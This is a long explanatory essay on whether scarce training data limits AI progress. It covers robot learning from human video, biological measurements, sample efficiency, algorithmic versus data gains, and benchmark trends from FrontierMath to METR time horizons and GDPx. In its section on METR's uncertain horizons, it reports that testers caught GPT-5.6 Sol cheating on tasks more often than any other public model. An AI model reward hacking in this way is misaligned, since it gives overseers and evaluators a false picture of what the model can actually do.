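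The comparison shows that a child takes in a lot of data besides words, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while a page of text may summarise years of work. People blind from birth still learn to reason and to handle objects. NVIDIA's million hours are more than 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, yet robots still can't handle objects as well as a four-year-old. More video alone is therefore unlikely to be enough. A child also feels what it touches and sees the results of its own movements.

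Video shows what a hand did but not how hard it squeezed, and a robot's hand has different joints and limits from a person's. Developers try to extract movements from video by tracking the hand's position in each frame and converting it into movements for the robot. Alternatively, they train a separate model to compress the change between frames into a short code, called a latent action, that can stand for similar movements by a person or a robot.

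*LAPT-Scale* (2026) compared these approaches on a real robot, keeping the robot data fixed and adding human video. Each figure is the average success rate over three tasks, with 20 attempts at each:

| Labels on the human video | No video | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked hand movements | 55.0% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| Latent actions | 55.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% | 85.0% |

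Video raised success by 30 percentage points with latent actions, but with tracked hands the gain appeared and then disappeared. Results for individual tasks varied widely (one went from 50% to 100% and then to 40% with tracked hands), so the exact figures matter less than the evidence that the same video can help a lot or not at all.

Other results are also mixed. *UniWAM* (2026) trained models on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data, with and without an equal amount of human video. Its results suggest that the video hurt performance in small collections and helped in large ones, provided that the model also learned from written descriptions of the movements. But *EgoScale* (2026), which used tracked hand movements, found steady gains on real robots as human video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. 易 reports that NVIDIA trained its GR00T 2 model on over 400,000 hours of human video, and that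 average progress through 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%. That average includes partly finished tasks, so the share of tasks completed may be lower.

Robots can learn actions from video, and cheap footage can replace much of the expensive robot data. Video seems most useful for teaching robots where to reach and in what order to do things. It can't replace data on force and touch, so companies such as Mecka AI are developing gloves that measure how firmly a person grips a glass. Most existing online video is even less useful because it wasn't filmed from the worker's point of view and often doesn't show the hands clearly.

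### Measurements nobody has made

Experimental biology has a more basic shortage. Someone could film a cook tomorrow, but no amount of filming or web crawling will show how an untested drug affects a heart cell, because a scientist has to run the experiment first.

Models can do very well where scientists have made enough of the right measurements. Over the half-century to 2020, biologists deposited about 170,000 protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. At a commonly quoted cost of $100,000 each, these represented about $17 billion of laboratory work. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from this archive, and from much larger databases of protein sequences, to predict the shapes of many other proteins about as accurately as experiments could. The archive suited machine learning unusually well because every entry recorded the same kind of information, a protein's structure,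 in a standard format. AlphaFold 2 is much less reliable on questions the archive hardly covers, such as how a single mutation changes a protein's stability.

Predicting how cells respond to change has gone less well. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested several models in *Nature Methods* in 2025, including scGPT, which had trained on measurements of 33 million cells. One test asked what happens to a cell's gene activity when scientists alter two genes at once. None of the models beat a simple calculation that added the effects of altering each gene alone. Most of the cells in scGPT's training data had been measured in their ordinary state, so the data included few experiments in which cells had been altered.

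Newer collections contain more experiments, and models trained on them may do better. Tahoe-100M, released in 2025, has measurements of 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines treated with about 380 drugs, most of them at three doses. But that covers only around 19,000 combinations of drug and cell line, and it includes no healthy cells. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million possible pairs, before counting different drugs or cell types. Laboratories will never test more than a small fraction of these combinations, so a useful model has to predict the rest from the experiments they choose to run.

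## Do AI systems need less data than they used to?

Nobody will ever record every job or run every experiment, so some gaps in the data are permanent. They would matter much less if a model could learn an unfamiliar task from a handful of examples, as people often can. Researchers call a learner more sample-efficient the less data it needs to become competent at something. A very sample-efficient model wouldn't be confined to what its training set covers, because it could learn the rest on the job.

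### How much data people need

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that gives:

2,000 words × 16 hours × 365 days × 18 years ≈ 210 million words

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 165,000 times Patel's rounded figure of 200 million. Patel puts the difference at close to a millionfold, but that would require a training set of about 200 trillion tokens, far more than any developer has disclosed using.

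The gap doesn't close once a model has learned the basics. Patel points out that AI companies hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill, such as turning old files into polished Word documents, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. Andrew Ng similarly observes in The Batch's *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3, Runway’s Interactive Worlds, Disney’s Alliance With OpenAI* that a model trained on the whole public web still struggles with some writing styles that many editors could imitate.

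### Is the comparison fair?

The fullest defence of AI systems is an essay on the forum LessWrong, written partly in answer to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. The essay argues that most comparisons pit a person with years of experience against a network that starts from random numbers. It describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the things people recognise in a simple video game, such as ladders and monsters. When they hid the main visual clues together, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. When they removed most of these clues from a similar game, a learning program was largely unaffected because it had never relied on them.

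Evolution might count as a very long pretraining run, since it supplies some of what people bring to a task. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold a trained model. It has about 3 billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, while the largest models take up terabytes. Evolution must have supplied something more compact, such as a good learning procedure and drives like curiosity. These would still give people an advantage over a randomly initialised network, but people would have to acquire nearly all their detailed knowledge after birth.

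People learn a lot through their senses, but estimates of how much data this involves differ by a factor of thousands. The LessWrong essay calculates that the eyes send the brain about 300 terabytes by age 12, roughly 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. Patel estimates that all the senses together take in the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The essay's figure has the same weakness as LeCun's, because much of what the eyes send is repetition. Patel points out that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, yet are as intelligent as anyone else.

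The brain's size may matter too. It has around 150 trillion synapses (the connections between nerve cells), while one of the largest AI models has a rumoured 10 trillion parameters, and larger models need less data to reach the same loss. But the loss formula limits how far size alone can help. Chinchilla's loss included a size penalty of 0.0815 and a data penalty of 0.0752. With infinitely many parameters the size penalty would vanish, so the data penalty could rise to 0.1567 without making the total any worse:

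2085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.1567

Solving this gives a D of about 190 billion tokens, which is roughly a seventh of the 1.4 trillion that Chinchilla used but still nearly 1,000 times what a person gets. Patel did the same calculation with slightly different constants and got a factor of about 10. If the formula holds, people must learn in a way it doesn't describe.

Driving is a test case for these arguments. A teenager learns to drive in about 30 hours, while Waymo's cars have driven around 200 million miles without a driver. The essay describes those 30 hours as fine-tuning after nearly two decades of pretraining. Byrnes agreed that the raw comparison is unfair and proposed a fairer one, in which a program spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then gets 30 hours of driving lessons. He argued that no existing program could learn to drive that way,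 or someone would already have done it, since it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

The essay's author replied that such a model wouldn't fit in a car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters. The author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Byrnes's argument is stronger. The limits of a car's computer don't explain why nobody has demonstrated such a model in a data centre, and two years of driving is far more than 30 hours. Prior experience and model size explain part of the gap, but a large part seems to come from how current systems learn.

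### Learning language from 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, tests how far better methods can reduce the amount of text a model needs to learn language. Teams train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, and the organisers treat 100 million as roughly what a child has heard by age 13. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that winners of the first contest outscored Llama 2, a Meta model trained on vastly more text, on the contest's own tests.

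Many of the tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed winners of the first three contests and related studies. They found that models trained on about as much language as a child encounters generally still did worse than people on these tests. Making the text more like what children hear had mixed effects. Presenting simple text before complex text didn't reliably help, but choosing what the model saw next based on its progress did.

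The word limit is also less strict than it sounds. Teams in the first two contests could train on the same words as often as they liked, and later teams could make up to ten passes, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The winner of the second contest trained on equal parts of the contest's own collection, filtered web pages, and Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by a language model. That model had learned from far more than 100 million words, so the winner may have benefited from much more human writing than the word limit suggests.

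Even so, these models learned a good deal of grammar from a tiny fraction of the usual amount of text. A leading model probably needs most of its trillions of tokens to learn facts and skills rather than grammar, and the contests provide little evidence about how to learn those from less data.

### Better algorithms or better data?

Researchers have measured progress in compute efficiency much more than progress in data efficiency. They estimate how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. If an old method takes 10^20 FLOP and a new one takes 10^19, the new method is ten times as compute-efficient.

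In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that the gain is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because developers seldom disclose their compute and most tests become too easy within a few years. Ho also doubts that new algorithms could explain so large a gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold a year would mean a nearly millionfold difference between them, yet their designs are fairly similar.

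One explanation is that a few inventions become more valuable as developers use more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier Epoch AI estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without various improvements. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times more efficient, much less than the 21.7 times they would have reached if their separate gains had multiplied.

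Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to the largest compute budgets of 2023, they attributed a 352-fold gain to the Transformer and a 3.7-fold gain to the better balance of parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended. Smaller improvements contributed another factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. They extrapolated a very long way, since none of their models had more than 29 million parameters. The total is also about a sixth of the original estimate. Better data, which they did not test, might explain some of the difference.

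Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data has mattered far more than most changes to algorithms. Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published training method and one public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. Matching the test scores of the 2019 combination took 12 times less compute with the 2025 data and 3.7 times less with the 2025 method.

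This experiment probably overstates how much data matters for the largest models. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, so it gains more from careful filtering. The tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, which resemble the educational pages that modern filters tend to keep. Patel and Han also observe that many changes to model design were valuable because they made huge training runs possible, a benefit their own small runs couldn't measure.

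Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reached a similar view by dividing progress into categories. He credits better learning algorithms with less than a tenfold gain since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and the corrected balance of parameters and data. He puts data in a separate category, along with longer prompts, software tuned to particular chips, and changes that can't be expressed as efficiency, such as reinforcement learning. As a check, he considered nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes's rough explanation for this 600-fold saving is:

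6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better algorithms) × 2.5 (tuned software) × 8 (better data) = 600

Another 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls by about two-thirds a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Byrnes thinks most of that drop comes from distilling ever better large models.

| Source | What it counts | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
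| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, including data | 10 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Algorithms, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | Algorithms and data in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times |
| Byrnes | Learning algorithms since 2018, without the Transformer | About 1.3 times |

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the lower ones leave out reinforcement learning and expert-written data, on which developers have recently spent heavily.

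### Less compute or less data?

The number of tokens needed grows only with the square root of compute, so a gain in compute efficiency usually means a smaller gain in data efficiency. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57 times a year, compute efficiency rises about 15-fold over six years, so a developer could have reached the same scores in 2025 with about a quarter of the tokens needed six years earlier.

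That saving in training tokens also depends on collecting more text first. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. The 2025 collection came from crawls of the whole web, which its makers searched for the most useful pages, throwing away most of the text.

Some methods get more from a fixed amount of human text, including the stronger weight decay and ensembles that help with repeated data. The LessWrong essay describes two others. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 160 million tokens of grid patterns, each produced by a random rule that the model had to work out. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining (2025) finds pairs of related documents, trains a model to write one from the other, and adds the documents this model writes to the training set. In question answering, this gave up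 to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have.

The largest reductions in data use so far have been in games. EfficientZero V2 learns to predict what will happen in a game, then plans by trying out moves in its predictions. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human benchmark on 15. On Private Eye, where points are rare and a player has to explore, it scored 100, while the benchmark was about 70,000. Byrnes objects that the program has practiced for far more than two hours if imagined moves count. That objection is reasonable when comparing brains with machines, but it hardly matters to a developer who is short of real data, because imagined moves require only compute. However, a program can learn to predict an Atari game much more easily than what happens in an office.

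### Learning an unfamiliar game

Models need far less data to learn something from a prompt than to learn it in training. The LessWrong essay notes that a leading model can often use a new notation after one example, or unfamiliar software after reading the manual once. The Batch describes a method that taught a language model to interpret new kinds of data, such as astronomical images, from as few as 32 examples. The method worked because the researchers had already trained the system on large collections of ordinary images, audio and video.

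As with GPT-3, it is hard to tell whether a model in such cases is learning or recognising something similar from its training. The ARC-AGI tests are designed to separate the two by using puzzles that exist nowhere else. In the original version, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Language models did badly until developers let them adapt during the test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best contest entries in 2024 reached about 55% using test-time training, which briefly trains the model on each puzzle's own examples. By the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5%.

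*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a version made of small video games with no instructions. The player must find out what the buttons do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. It scores an AI system by how many actions it takes on each level it completes:

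level score = (actions by a good human player ÷ actions by the AI)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so a system that matched people on the first of five levels in every game and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. That score could mean that Astra finished every level but took about 26% more actions than the human players, or that it matched them on most levels and failed the rest. The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps from earlier turns.

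The rise is strong evidence that AI systems can now learn the rules of an unfamiliar game in about as many moves as a person. It doesn't show that they need as little data as people overall, because the score doesn't count what a model learned in training or how much it reasons between moves.

It also leaves open how much Astra had practised on similar games. The foundation believes that developers' models had trained on large numbers of puzzles resembling the first two ARC tests, whether or not the developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC puzzles assign to them, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or colours. A developer could likewise generate thousands of games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The foundation tried to guard against this by making the private games unlike the 25 public ones, and Astra's score comes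 from private games. But OpenAI hasn't published what Astra trained on, so outsiders can't tell how new those games were to it.

Special preparation can produce misleading scores. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for a few of the public games, then tried the harnesses on other games. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% without a harness to 97.1% with one in one game, but stayed at 0% in another.

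### Keeping what was learned

A model normally loses what it learned in a session when the session ends, because its parameters haven't changed, unless the software saves notes or the old text. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that this wastes the most valuable data, because only real work shows how a particular company operates and which mistakes the model tends to make there.

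One solution is to keep everything in the context, the text a model can draw on at once. If six months of work fitted, the model might not need to change its parameters. But context takes a lot of memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, compared with 0.075 bits of parameters for each token it trained on. At that rate, a million tokens of context would take 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model. Newer designs compress the context, but this risks losing details. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the method matters even within a single game.

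Developers can also train a model on data from its use after release. The programming tool Cursor does this with the model that suggests code edits, training it on whether users accept its suggestions. That model handles over 400 million requests a day, all of which provide training for the same skill. But a company that wants a model to learn its billing procedures might have only a few hundred examples, far too few for ordinary training to work well. Training on them could also overwrite things the model had already learned.

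Patel's preferred solution is on-policy self-distillation, which uses a model as its own teacher. Suppose a model has spent a week working on a company's accounts and still has that work in its context. The developer gives the same problem to a copy of the model without the context and adjusts the copy's parameters so its predictions move closer to the experienced version's. Nobody has to grade the work, and the copy gets feedback on every token rather than one score at the end. But the copy can only learn what the experienced version worked out correctly, and Patel gives no measurements of how much a model would retain after months of this.

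He also suggests "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its workplace and practises in it between sessions. This approach worked for EfficientZero V2. The simulation has to be accurate, because a model that has misunderstood how its company works would practise the wrong thing.

AI systems can be very useful even if they still need a lot of data, as Patel and the LessWrong essay acknowledge, because a developer trains a model once and uses it billions of times. If the data for a skill costs $10 million, that is $10 per user when a million people use the skill, but $100,000 per user when only 100 do. Developers therefore have good reason to collect data for common work, but models would have to learn rare jobs and the habits of individual workplaces from the few examples available.

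## How fast is the range of tasks widening?

If training data limits the range of tasks AI systems can do, their abilities should grow fastest where people have left plenty of records of the work and a program can grade attempts at it. Mathematics and programming fit that description best, while design, legal work and research planning lack plentiful records, automatic grading or both. Researchers have tested models in all of these fields, in some more than once, so a rough comparison is possible.

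### Mathematics and software

One of the hardest mathematics tests is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. Each problem has a definite answer, so a program can mark it. The best model scored about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, solving 42 of 43 problems.

The later score comes from a corrected set, which Epoch AI published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The errors can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the problems in the original tier had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the full tier would have meant only about 9% on the remaining problems.

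Models may since have gone further. In November Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, unsolved since 1859. He added that Anthropic had cut the proof to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Other mathematicians need to confirm the claim, because Lean can't check whether the hypothesis was stated correctly.

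For software, the best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

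p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the model completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can work unattended.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since then. In January 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, at 60 minutes. By May, METR had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The horizon therefore doubled at least four times in about 15 months.

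### Why recent horizons are uncertain

METR warns that measured time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks are too short to test models at that level. METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks in its January suite, and it relied on estimates for the rest. With so few long tasks, the result depends heavily on which ones are in the suite. In another January note, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

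The human task times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that if those times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but it could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. Outsiders don't have the data to check whether it did.

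Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier growth was less impressive than it looks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already past this easier range.

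Reward hacking also affects the results. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated runs in which the model cheated. They caught it cheating more often than any other public model they had tested with the same basic software.

### Work that is harder to record or grade

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the measure to existing tests in other fields, using less detailed data. The horizon for operating a computer through its screen was roughly 100 times shorter than in most other fields. However, METR found similar exponential growth in fields with very different horizons.

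That counts against the idea that scarce data slows growth. A hundredfold gap is between six and seven doublings, so if horizons double every four months in both fields, computer use is a little over two years behind software. On this evidence, a shortage of recordings could put a field behind without slowing its progress.

Computer use still lagged well behind software tasks in 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 long desktop tasks that involve several applications, and a program checks the final state of the machine. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. In June 2026, the best rate of full completion was 20.6%. With a 16-hour horizon and k equal to 1, the curve above gives about 91% for a 1.6-hour software task.

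Full completion is a harsh standard because a job with one wrong entry counts as a failure. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also reports a partial score, which averages the credit earned on each task. The harness avoids some of the difficulty of using screens by letting the model run text commands as well as click and type. Language models' training data contains many text commands but few recordings of people using a mouse.

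Freelance work is harder to grade. The Remote Labor Index, which its makers describe in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, tests AI agents on real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's work. The index has 240 projects worth $144,000 altogether, according to the technology news site The Decoder. When it came out in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 4.8. The newer models also ran in better agent software, so better models account for only part of the rise.

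Models score lower on a newer test of professional work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology, and the best model scored only 12%. The Turkish site Tamindir reports that every model scored zero in law and that only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance (*En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*). Safety filters lowered some totals. GPT-6 Astra came third, but it would have come first without cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where the filters intervened. The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, which benefit when models appear to need more of it.

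Results in law and finance also depend on how much of the job the model has to do itself. In GDPx's finance tasks, an agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files. OpenAI claims that its newer GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. OpenAI also claims more than twice Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate on legal assignments that come with a detailed brief. Models may be much better at a well-defined part of a professional job than at the whole job.

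### AI research as a test case

Forethought uses AI research as its example of a field with plenty of code but few records of good judgement. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight.

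Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models, so success didn't simply depend on how much code is on the web. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents probably did worse at writing the code because it has to work inside a large private system with unwritten requirements, whereas the state of a training run is visible in its logs. The tasks may also have differed in length.

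In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these figures to criticize extrapolations from METR's chart. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 times greater for OpenAI and 41 times greater for Google.

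Part of that gap arises because the professionals METR timed were new to each project. Naam notes that someone who knows the work well might be up to ten times faster. That would leave a factor of three or four, which could come from the messiness of real work. Length also seems to be a weaker guide to difficulty in real work than in METR's tests. At OpenAI, agents apparently fail one in five 15-minute tasks, yet finish nearly half of those that take two to four hours.

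Agents do much worse when the task is to judge what is worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, though a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of them ended similarly.

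METR has since found the same weakness. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new evaluations of AI models, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Philosophy has plenty of written records, but no program can check whether a score is right.

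### Does ability follow the data?

| Kind of work | Earlier score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| Software (METR's 50% horizon) | 60 minutes, early 2025 | At least 16 hours, May 2026 |
| Research tasks of 2 to 4 hours at OpenAI | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |
| Research tasks of 4 to 8 hours at OpenAI | 13%, March 2026 | 35%, October 2026 |
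| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 2.5%, late 2025 | 16.1%, mid-2026 |
| Long computer tasks (OSWorld 2.0) | – | 20.6%, June 2026 |
| Professional work in 11 fields (GDPx) | – | 12%, November 2026 |
| Legal work (GDPx) | – | 0%, November 2026 |

Where there are two scores, we can roughly compare speed using odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). At an annual rate, the odds of solving a Tier 4 mathematics problem rose more than a hundredfold, those of completing a freelance project about 20-fold, and those of completing OpenAI's research tasks six- to ninefold.

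Mathematics is far ahead, as the data explanation predicts. But freelance projects, which need human graders, improved faster than research tasks at OpenAI, many of which involve code. This difference may not be real, because better agent software helped raise the freelance scores, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved.

The scores better fit a narrower explanation, that reliable grading matters more than plentiful records. Few people have written about problems like those in Tier 4, but a program can mark the answers. The games in ARC-AGI-3 also had automatic scoring and no written record, and scores on them rose sharply within six months. Law has an enormous public record of statutes and court opinions, but models still scored zero on GDPx's legal tasks. OSWorld 2.0 is a partial exception because a program grades its tasks too, but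 practice on them is expensive since it requires copies of the applications.

This evidence has serious faults. Naam points out that researchers build most benchmarks from tasks a program can grade, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work. Progress in fields without automatic graders is therefore mostly unmeasured and could be faster or slower than the table suggests. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

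Low scores on new benchmarks are also weak evidence of how fast AI systems are improving. Designers usually aim for tasks that current models fail, since a test that every model passes can't rank them. OSWorld 2.0 replaced a version whose tasks were mostly short, and the 20.6% score on it doesn't show whether agents had been improving quickly or slowly. A score of 12% on GDPx could be the start of a rapid rise, as a score of about 5% was on Tier 4.

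Programming may have abundant training material partly because developers chose to make models good at it, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* observes that METR measures programming, on which AI companies concentrate much of their effort. Programming tools sell well, so companies have bought training environments and hired experts to improve them. If they spend as much on finance or law, scores there could rise quickly, provided that experts can agree on how to grade the work.

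### Has the text limit slowed general progress?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, nearly 40 at launch, into one score. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the known results. This makes it possible to compare two models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

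Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though the earliest scores are very uncertain. Its later analysis found a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which learn through RL to work through problems at length. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

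There is no sign of a slowdown, even though the largest disclosed training sets stopped growing for about a year after early 2025. Either the biggest developers kept finding more text without disclosing it, or other methods made up for the shortage, as Forethought thinks. The second explanation has some support, because models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year over the same period, less than half the pace of the best models. But developers put their main effort into reasoning models, so the others might have improved faster with more attention.

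Progress inside one leading company may be even faster. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models' scores on well-specified tests were rising about twice as fast as before October 2025, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly.

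None of these figures measures how widely the progress has spread. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems in which models can't use external tools. Developers hadn't focused their RL on that set-up, but Epoch AI had too little early data to be sure that progress on the test hadn't accelerated.

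A single index has to weigh gains in different fields against each other, and there is no natural way to do this. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does, so a steady 14 points a year needn't mean steady improvement in anything else. Naam notes that among the models METR has measured, a gain of about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which is close to METR's trend. This agreement suggests the index tracks software ability well. But the index can't reveal a gap in a field its benchmarks don't cover, so models that learned nothing about legal work could still gain 14 points a year from programming and mathematics.

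## Will data hold back AI progress, or will AI progress remove the need for data?

Models still do badly at much of the work that leaves few records or that no program can grade, and forecasters disagree about what will change this. In *A Stargate for Data* (2026), the AI researcher Will Depue argues that developers will have to collect data on nearly every job, and that automation will advance only as fast as they collect this data. The range of work AI can do would then widen one expensive data set at a time. Forethought expects AI systems to take over AI research first, then invent ways of learning that need no more data than a person does. Most of the remaining gaps could then close within about a year of those inventions.

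### The case for collecting everything

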